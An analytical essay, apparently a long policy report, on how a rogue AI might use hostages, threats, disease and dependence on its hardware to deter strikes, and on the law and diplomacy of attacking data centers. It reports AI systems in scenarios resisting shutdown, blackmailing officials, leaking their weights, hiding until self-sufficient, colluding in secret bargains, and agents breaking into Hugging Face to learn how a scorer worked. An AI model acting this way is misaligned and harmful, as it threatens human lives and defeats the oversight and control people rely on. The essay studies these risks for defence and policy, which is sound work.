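The calculation assumes that the AI would spare the billion people if nobody attacked. Suppose there were a 30 percent chance that it would kill them anyway. A strike would then raise that chance only to 50 percent, and would be worthwhile if its chance of success were more than about 8 percent (0.2 / 2.4). The threat is therefore much weaker if nobody trusts the AI to keep its word.

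The AI might also be unable to retaliate after a successful strike. If it carried out the threat only when the strike failed, the condition would become *spL* > (1 − *s*)*qH*, and the threshold would fall to 17 percent. But if the strike itself carried an expected loss of 500 million lives, for instance because it risked a nuclear war with a country where the AI was running, the original threshold would double to 42 percent.

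Leaders also don't weigh all deaths equally. A president who ordered a strike would feel responsible for people the AI killed in retaliation, and might feel less responsible for a catastrophe that followed from waiting. This would make a threat more effective than it would be if leaders only compared expected deaths.

A government can also put off the decision, but delay could be what the AI wants. If the AI spread from 20 sites to 40 while leaders deliberated, the chance of destroying every site would fall from 36 percent to 13 percent. A threat that delayed the attack by a few days might be enough to make it pointless.

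### Hostages in published scenarios

The most detailed examples of an AI holding people hostage come from scenarios that writers invented to explore what a rogue AI might do.

The simplest hostage is anything useful that runs on the same machines as the AI. A strike would destroy it too, so the AI does not have to make a threat. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecasting scenario from the AI Futures Project, officials rely so heavily on an AI adviser that losing it would feel as disabling as working without a laptop. In a sequel, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), governments shut down roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing power to enforce a treaty, and some people fear complete economic collapse. Bombing would be more sudden than a planned shutdown. Governments could weaken this deterrent in advance by keeping hospital, payment and emergency systems on separate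 machines, although the duplicate systems would be expensive.

An AI could also gain control of weapons or infrastructure. In the sequel, a misaligned AI called Agent-4 leaks its own weights and offers to help several dozen governments. More than a dozen begin using it, and many countries eventually put it in charge of targeting for drone swarms and cruise missiles. The hosts include Russia, India and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons, so anyone who bombed Agent-4's data centers there might have to fight a nuclear power as well as the AI. This is probably Agent-4's strongest protection in the story, and it relies on governments that already have a credible deterrent and want to keep an AI they find useful.

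Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who writes about AI risk, had suggested something similar in the Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He imagines AIs setting up a "headquarters" on property that officially belongs to human allies, where they can run servers without interference. The AIs could acquire enough destructive power and allies that people would hesitate to attack the headquarters, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. They might also blackmail political leaders or company heads. Karnofsky adds that the full scale of the danger could remain unclear, which would keep a government's estimate of *p* low. He calls this part of his essay "necessarily speculative" and offers these scenarios as examples.

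Civilians could be hostages simply because they live near a data center. Their presence would matter little if the attacker used a conventional bomb, but a great deal if it used a nuclear weapon. Either weapon would endanger anyone living or working at a headquarters like Karnofsky's.

The most frightening hostage scenarios involve disease. In the AI Futures sequel, Agent-4 works with a few terrorist groups to produce dangerous viruses and is prepared to use them if negotiations fail. A disease could keep spreading even after every copy of the AI was destroyed.

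Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also use a pandemic in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI called Sable escapes its developer's control, and the disease comes in several waves, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as one possible story, in a part of the book titled "One Extinction Scenario" (SuperSummary, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). On the book's website, *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* argues that blocking Sable's route would not save anyone, because a superintelligence would find another. This claim is much broader than the story can support, and it depends on how much more capable than people the AI is.

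Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is less convinced. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he calls that scenario's biological attack "far from the slam-dunk" it appears to be, and asks what would happen if the defenders had powerful AI too. Better ways to detect and treat new diseases would be useful even if no AI ever went rogue, and they would lower *H* and with it the value of the threat.

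### An AI that makes no demands

In the worse of AI 2027's two endings, the AI never takes hostages. By the end of 2027 it could plausibly seize power openly, but people might still manage to "pull the plug", so it works through ordinary politics. It might blackmail an especially stubborn official, but only when it is extremely sure that nobody will find out. People come to trust it and build robots under its direction. It attacks in 2030, when they can no longer stop it.

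The scenario's forecasters acknowledge that they are guessing, and compare predicting such a system's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. But their reasoning matches the calculation above, in which looking harmless protects an AI better than threatening people does. An open threat might therefore be a sign of weakness. An AI that could wait would have little reason to reveal itself, so the AI most likely to threaten people may be one that people have already discovered.

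### Could it survive carrying out its threat?

Before his paper on nuclear pulses and internet shutdowns, Vermeer led a 2025 RAND study of whether an AI could cause human extinction. He described the results in a Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team hypothesized that no scenario would make AI conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tested this hypothesis against nuclear war, disease and climate change.

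They concluded that launching all of the world's 12,000-plus nuclear warheads would probably not kill everyone. Even a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. They did find extinction plausible from a combination of diseases, if the AI could also reach the communities that isolated themselves, or from very large quantities of greenhouse gases much more potent than carbon dioxide.

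Vermeer's team also concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it adopted extinction as an objective, controlled the physical systems that create the threat, persuaded people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and could keep operating without people to support it.

These are the requirements for killing everyone, and a hostage-taker needs to do much less. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports the study's finding that an AI with access to critical systems and the power to make decisions could cause considerable devastation even if it could not wipe out humanity. A threat to destroy one large city might deter a government that thought the AI only moderately dangerous.

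But people would have good reason to doubt the largest threats, such as killing everyone, if the AI making them still depended on human support. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, compares an AI that kills everyone before securing its supply chain to a murder-suicide. It might happen, but it would be a strange plan for an AI seeking long-term power.

A smaller threat would be easier to believe, because the AI could survive without most of humanity. It would need the workers who keep its machines and power supply going, and the people who feed and supply those workers. Nobody knows how many people that is. If the AI could credibly threaten to kill at most 100 million people, and the other numbers in the calculation stayed the same, a strike with more than a 2 percent chance of success would be worthwhile.

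People might also maintain the AI because it forced them to. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI that had taken control could order some people to work against others, and would then have as much time as it needed to cause extinction. That is a fair reply to the idea that extinction requires an army of robots, but it applies less well to a rogue AI trying to prevent an attack, because such an AI does not yet control the governments that might attack it.

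An AI's dependence on people would also restrain it less if it expected to lose every copy soon, since it would have nothing further to lose by killing the people who maintained it. Any copies that expected to survive would still need people to provide electricity and repairs, so killing those people would hurt them too. A strike that destroyed most of an AI's compute might therefore provoke less retaliation than one that seemed likely to eradicate it, at least if the AI cared about surviving and knew how many copies were left.

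### When it no longer needs people

This limit would disappear if the AI could maintain itself. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, uses "self-sufficient AI" to mean AI with enough factories, mines, chip plants and robots to keep running and growing even if every human died. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the AI releases its disease only after robots have built an economy of this kind.

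An AI might not need all of this at once. Existing chips would last for years, so it could do without new chip factories for a while if it had power, cooling and a way to make repairs. This would be risky, though, because it could not be sure of building the rest in time.

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that people would see a conventional robot workforce being built and attack it before it was finished. *AI 2027* suggests they might not, because they might think the robots were working for them. In its scenario, the United States and China each build robots because they fear the other's weapons, and investors pay for the factories because they expect to get rich. People can see the factories, which are producing a million robots a month by the end of 2028.

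According to The Spectator, even Yudkowsky and Soares write in their book that a new superintelligence would probably need people at first. During that time people could threaten to stop work, and an AI with no robots of its own would have to take that threat seriously.

### Could people deter the AI?

In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet argue that deterrence requires an opponent that can perceive threats, weigh consequences and change its behavior to avoid punishment. The three work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. They think a highly capable rogue AI is unlikely to have those incentives. Once it could copy itself and secure its own computing power or energy, sanctions, legal penalties and even physical force might lose their effect.

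Their argument is stronger for some kinds of AI than for others. To respond to a threat, an AI needs a goal that losing its computers would prevent it from reaching, and some ability to predict what people will do. It does not need to feel fear. The AIs in the sequel to AI 2027 supposedly lack the human fear of retaliation, but people in effect deter them. The AIs estimate their chance of taking over at only 10 percent and decide to negotiate.

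A threat could deter an AI only if it targeted something the AI valued. In AI 2027, individual copies of the misaligned AI don't mind being shut down, because this happens routinely in their work, but the copies as a group try to preserve themselves and gain influence. Threatening one data center would not deter such an AI unless losing it would hurt the group's survival or influence.

Some rogue AIs might have goals so narrow that there would be little to bargain over. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer worked. Threatening to destroy them might have achieved nothing, while canceling the test could have removed their reason to continue. Before making threats, a government would want the developer to find out what the AI was trying to do.

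People could also offer the AI something. An AI that expected a 10 percent chance of getting everything it wanted, and otherwise nothing, should accept any reliable offer worth more than a tenth of what it wanted. Vermeer left deterrence, coercion and persuasion out of his study of technical options, but he thinks they are likely to be critical parts of an overall strategy.

In the sequel, the misaligned AIs get much more. They negotiate with Elara-3, an American AI that shares its makers' values, and end up with the rights to three-quarters of the universe beyond Earth. The misaligned AIs would probably lose if they fought, but Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and would rather accept a smaller share than risk losing everything. It also concedes more because it cares more about the hostages. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, found the sequence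 of events a bit too fast and too optimistic, although he says similar things happen quite often in the group's exercises.

A real agreement would be difficult to enforce. People could promise to leave the AI one data center and then bomb it after finding the other copies, and the AI could promise to stop spreading while it kept copies in hiding. In both stories the parties design a new AI to enforce the treaty, but in the worse ending of AI 2027 the new system carries out a secret bargain between the two countries' AIs and later wipes out humanity. A government that let AIs draft the agreement would have to check whose interests it served, and people may be unable to do that if the AIs are much more capable than they are.

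Researchers have started to study how to protect an AI negotiator from threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) gives a language model an additional goal that its owner does not care about. The aim is for the model to respond to threats against that goal as it would to threats against the owner's real interests. If someone threatens the substitute goal to win concessions and then carries out the threat, the owner loses nothing. Of four methods, additional training and a three-step procedure that translated each threat into an ordinary one worked about equally well. This might help an AI that negotiates on a government's behalf, but only if the rogue AI chose to threaten the substitute. It would have no reason to do so if it could threaten people directly and their leaders were listening.

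The rogue AI might also know how those leaders would respond. Generous and colleagues point out that developers train AI on public discussions of how to detect and counter malicious AI, and compare this to giving an adversary the war plans. A government that had published what it would give up to avoid an attack could expect the AI to demand at least that much. The Los Alamos researchers want better secrecy, and dedicated teams with resources in place before an AI escapes control.

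An AI that did not communicate would be harder to bargain with, but it would also have more trouble using hostages. People would not know what it was threatening to do or how to prevent it, so they would have little reason not to attack, except to protect services that a strike would destroy. Participants in RAND's exercise faced silent agents and discussed how to attack them.

Governments could still announce their terms publicly and assume that an AI with internet access would read them. They could also show the terms through their actions, for instance by cutting power only to sites from which the AI was launching attacks. But copies of the AI might respond differently, and one copy's restraint would not bind the others. If the attacks stopped, people would not know whether the AI had accepted the terms, run short of chips or begun preparing something else.

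## Who could lawfully order a strike, and how would other states react?

A government already has much of the legal power it would need to shut down or seize a data center on its own territory, though its right to destroy one is less clear. Bombing a data center abroad is normally illegal unless the host country agrees, and a host that had not agreed could lawfully fight back. A nuclear strike would be far more dangerous, because other nuclear powers might mistake it for the start of a war against them.

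### A data center at home

In the United States, the government would usually go to court to stop a company's AI system. A judge can order the company to switch it off, or issue a warrant for agents to enter the site and seize the machines. Warrants can also cover computers whose owners are unaware of any problem. In April 2021 a judge allowed the FBI to delete malicious software that hackers had left on hundreds of privately owned servers, and agents did so without asking the owners first. The same procedure might let agents delete copies of an AI if they knew which machines held the copies.

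A president who wanted to act without a court would have less legal authority to rely on. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest, in response to a threat from abroad. That power would apply more readily to a Chinese company's model than to an American company's. The Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close communications facilities when there is a threat of war, but Congress had telephone lines and radio stations in mind, and it is uncertain how far the act covers the internet.

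Courts might also reject a claim that the emergency alone gave the president authority to act. In 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to keep a steelworkers' strike from interrupting production during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. Several justices gave weight to the fact that Congress had considered letting presidents seize factories and decided against it. If Congress debated and rejected the bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI shutdown, a later president might therefore be in a weaker position than if nobody had proposed it.

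The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally bars soldiers from enforcing domestic law. The Insurrection Act makes an exception for action against rebels and rioters, but not against software. In 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder wrote that he could imagine a president lawfully ordering lethal force inside the United States in an extraordinary case such as the attack on Pearl Harbor, but he was discussing attacks by people.

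The owner of a bombed data center might not get compensation. In December 1941 the US Army destroyed oil depots in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese, and the Supreme Court later ruled that the government did not have to pay for them. A court might be more willing to order payment if the government could have unplugged the machines instead.

British law is more explicit about who could give the order and how long the power would last. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations that allow officials to confiscate or destroy property, with or without compensation. The emergency must threaten serious harm, for instance to human life, energy or communications, and existing laws must be inadequate. Parliament has to approve the regulations within seven days, and they expire after 30. Ministers did not use these powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic,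 so nobody knows how a court would apply them to a data center.

The European Union has a milder option than a military strike. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require companies to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, and to fine those that refuse. A withdrawal or recall would take a dangerous model off the European market, but it would not stop a system that had escaped its developer's control.

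### Attacking another country's data center

The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, but an attack does not break this rule if the host country agrees to it. Consent is the simplest legal basis for a strike in response to a rogue AI. A government frightened by a rogue AI on its territory might well agree, although it could usually cut the power itself.

A state that attacked without consent would probably claim self-defense, which Article 51 of the UN Charter allows "if an armed attack occurs". On the strictest reading, that armed attack must already have begun. Many governments also accept action against an imminent attack, and their lawyers often cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. British forces burned it in 1837, and the American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain would have to show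 a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". In 2002 George W. Bush's administration claimed a much broader right to attack threats before they had fully formed, which most governments have not accepted.

A preventive strike on an AI project would be lawful only under something like the Bush reading. Even a government sure that a rival would build a superintelligence within a year could not call that an imminent attack in Webster's sense. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view would reply that the rule works only if a victim can see an attack coming and still fend it off, and that nobody could fend off a superintelligence. That is a serious argument for changing the law, but the change would also let any government bomb a laboratory it sincerely feared, even one that posed no danger.

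A strike in response to an attack has a stronger legal case than one launched before any attack. If an AI running abroad were killing people by crashing vehicles and shutting off water, as in RAND's exercise, many governments would probably call that an armed attack. But the host country would not have carried it out. The United States faced a similar problem in 2014 when it bombed the Islamic State in Syria without the Syrian government's consent. It argued that a state may defend itself on foreign territory when the government there is unwilling or unable to stop the attacks. Other governments dispute this doctrine, but it is the closest fit for a rogue AI on foreign soil. Even then, the state planning the strike would normally have to ask the host to act first. Bombing a host that had offered to disconnect the machines would be very hard to justify.

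States have occasionally used force against a dangerous object without being in conflict with its owner. In 1967 the Liberian-registered tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, and Britain bombed the wreck to burn off its oil. No government protested. International lawyers treat the case as an example of necessity, the plea that a state had no other way to protect itself from a grave and imminent danger. But the wreck lay outside any other country's territory, and necessity does not excuse aggression against another state.

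The ban on threats also affects several proposals for preventive strikes. In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, explained that threatening to use force is illegal if using it would be. Announcing that the allies will bomb any unauthorized data center, as Yudkowsky proposes, might therefore break the Charter even before a strike.

### Could the UN or a treaty authorize it?

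The Security Council can authorize force against any country if nine of its 15 members agree and none of the five permanent members vetoes the resolution. Most AI chips are in the United States and China, which are both permanent members, so the Council is unlikely to authorize an attack on them there unless the host country wants it. It could more easily act against a smaller country that refused to shut down a dangerous site.

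A treaty alone cannot authorize strikes on states that have not joined it, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not accepted them. Members could agree in advance to attacks on their own territory, and the MIRI draft asks them to promise not to retaliate. But a member that bombed a non-member would still have to be acting in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval, because duties under the UN Charter override those under any other treaty.

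The Security Council can bind states that have not joined a treaty. In 2004 it ordered every country to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, including countries that had not signed the relevant treaties. If the United States and China agreed on limits for AI and the other permanent members did not veto them, the Council could impose those limits in the same way. Its resolution would be a far better legal basis for force than the treaty alone, but states outside the treaty might still defy it, as North Korea has for two decades defied the Council's demands to give up its nuclear weapons.

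### What attackers may lawfully hit

A state with a lawful reason to use force must still follow the laws of war. Attackers may target an object only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it gives a definite military advantage. They may not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with that advantage, and must choose less harmful means where they can.

The laws of war assume a war between human opponents. A data center from which a rogue AI was directing drones would probably qualify as a target. A laboratory training a commercial chatbot probably would not, which makes preventive strikes harder to justify. Most large sites also serve civilians, so the attackers would have to weigh the harm from cutting off service to banks and hospitals. If the AI might kill billions, almost any harm from one bomb could look proportionate, but only if the bomb were likely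 to stop the AI. The legality of a strike therefore depends partly on how likely it is to work.

A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) attack would be much harder to justify, because the laws of war forbid attacks whose effects cannot be limited to lawful targets. The pulse would black out hospitals in countries that had no part in the crisis. In its 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice found that using nuclear weapons would generally be illegal, but could not decide whether it would be illegal in an extreme case where a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this finding, which passed on the president's casting vote. A government that used a nuclear weapon against a rogue AI would presumably argue that it faced such a case.

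### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was not yet running, and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. Israel claimed self-defense, arguing that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make nuclear bombs. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and found that Iraq was entitled to redress, but it imposed no sanctions. The United States voted for the resolution and briefly delayed deliveries of fighter aircraft to Israel.

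Iraq was already at war with Iran and did not strike back at the time. France never rebuilt the reactor, so the raid ended that route to a bomb. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that Iraq had not had a real weapons program before the raid and began a secret one because of it. The secret program had to use a slower, more difficult method, so the raid may have delayed an Iraqi bomb while making Iraq much more determined to build one. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a large uranium enrichment effort that foreign governments had mostly missed.

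### Iran, 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, scientists and military commanders. On 22 June American bombers struck the underground enrichment plant at Fordow and two other sites. Israel claimed that Iran was close to a bomb, although the US director of national intelligence had testified in March that Iran was not building one. Donald Trump ordered the American strikes without a vote in Congress, and the Senate then rejected a resolution that would have limited his use of force against Iran.

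Israel and the United States invoked self-defense, but other governments split over the attacks. Russia and China called them illegal. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, shared the aim of the American strikes but found no legal basis for them. The Security Council met but adopted no resolution, and the United States could have vetoed one.

Iran retaliated at once. It fired more than 500 ballistic missiles and about 1,000 drones at Israel, killing around 30 people. Iranian officials counted more than 1,000 dead in Iran. On 23 June Iran also fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar, but it warned of the attack beforehand, and nobody died. A ceasefire began the next day, but the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, and Iran then hit Amazon's data centers in neighboring countries.

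A leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency suggested that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon estimated one to two years in July 2025. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors had monitored the sites, could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency, so foreign governments knew less about the program after the strikes than before.

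An AI project could probably recover faster. Iran needed centrifuges that few people can make, while a laboratory that still had its staff and a copy of its weights could resume work on any large cluster it could get access to. The attackers would also lose any information they had been getting about the project through inspections or informal contacts. Both precedents were preventive strikes by a stronger power on a country without nuclear weapons, so they give little idea of how China or the United States would respond.

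### Why a pulse would look like a first strike

One of Vermeer's four conditions for HEMP is that other nuclear powers would not respond with their own weapons. He argues that without multilateral communication and credible signals of intent, a pulse attack would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike and could provoke nuclear retaliation from adversaries and even partner countries.

Early warning systems can detect a missile but not the reason for launching it. American land-based missiles aimed at China would fly over Russia, so Russian officers would have to guess where they were going. A nuclear explosion high above a country is also a plausible way to begin a full-scale attack, since its electromagnetic pulse could damage the radars and communications needed for a response. A leader who waited might lose the ability to retaliate. Russia's published nuclear policy allows a nuclear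 response if it has reliable information that ballistic missiles are attacking its territory.

The size of the attack would further alarm other states. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov could dismiss a warning of five missiles as a false alarm, but nobody would mistake roughly 150 explosions for a computer error. An electromagnetic pulse over a single region would be less alarming, but it would leave the AI running everywhere else.

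### What prior notice could do

Governments already warn one another about missiles. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. Such notice works well for a test because it describes one missile falling into an empty stretch of sea, and other states can check whether that happens.

A warning about a HEMP attack would be much harder to believe. An attacker planning a real first strike would have good reason to send the same message, and the country receiving it could not check whether it was true until the weapons had exploded. The sender could make the message more credible by exploding the first weapons over its own territory, since few attackers would begin by damaging their own infrastructure. Even that might not convince Russia or China, because the US military has protected its most important systems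 against the pulse.

Giving notice has other drawbacks. A rogue AI that could read the message would have a day to spread or shield its machines. A hostile host could use the time to strengthen its air defenses. If a host believed the warning, it would probably offer to shut down the sites itself. Notice would therefore help most when the two governments trusted each other, which is also when a nuclear weapon would be least necessary.

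A conventional strike needs less explanation than a nuclear one, and warning the host state could make it considerably safer. The host could evacuate the building, move hospital and payment systems elsewhere, and tell its armed forces that the attack is not the start of a war. Iran gave warning before it attacked the US base in Qatar, which shows that even enemies can limit a conflict this way when both want it to end.

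### The channel between Washington and Beijing

*Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) traces the direct line between Washington and Moscow to an American working paper of December 1962, written soon after the Cuban missile crisis. The line was meant to prevent dangerous delays and misreadings of the other side's actions. In June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the aircraft leaving American carriers were only going to help the ship.

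The United States and China are now trying to set up something similar for AI. In May 2026 their leaders agreed to hold intergovernmental talks, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September the United States proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and on 25 and 26 September the two governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. The American text uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

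The US-China AI dialogue is part of the two countries' trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead it and have held a first session. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent suggested future talks could cover how to respond to uncontrollable autonomous agents. A trade forum is a reasonable place to start, but a warning about an airstrike would have to reach generals within minutes.

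As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Christopher LaRoche called a hotline a step in the right direction. He asked what would happen if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, and thought it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

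Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent announced that the two had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. The agreement would not restrict a human-ordered strike on a rogue AI.

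Also on 19 November, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia jointly reaffirmed that nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026) reports that they also pledged to discuss reducing nuclear risks. Those talks could cover how to tell a nuclear attack on an AI from an attack on a country, but the report does not indicate that anyone has raised this.

Older hotlines between the United States and China have a poor record. Under a 2008 agreement on military calls, either government can request a call and the other has 48 hours or more to respond, according to Fortune (2023). Kristen Gunness, an analyst at RAND, recalled that nobody in China picked up during an incident in March 2009. In Palisade's experiment, each copy of the AI took 30 to 60 minutes to make, so an AI making one copy at a time could make about 50 to 100 while Washington waited 48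 hours for a reply.

Even a well-staffed channel could pass on only what the governments knew. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some states require incident reports, but federal bills have stalled, and the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 sets no deadline for reporting to regulators. China's government has broad authority over its technology companies but splits their supervision among several agencies. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, Washington could not have explained the attack to Beijing until OpenAI had traced it, which took about a week.
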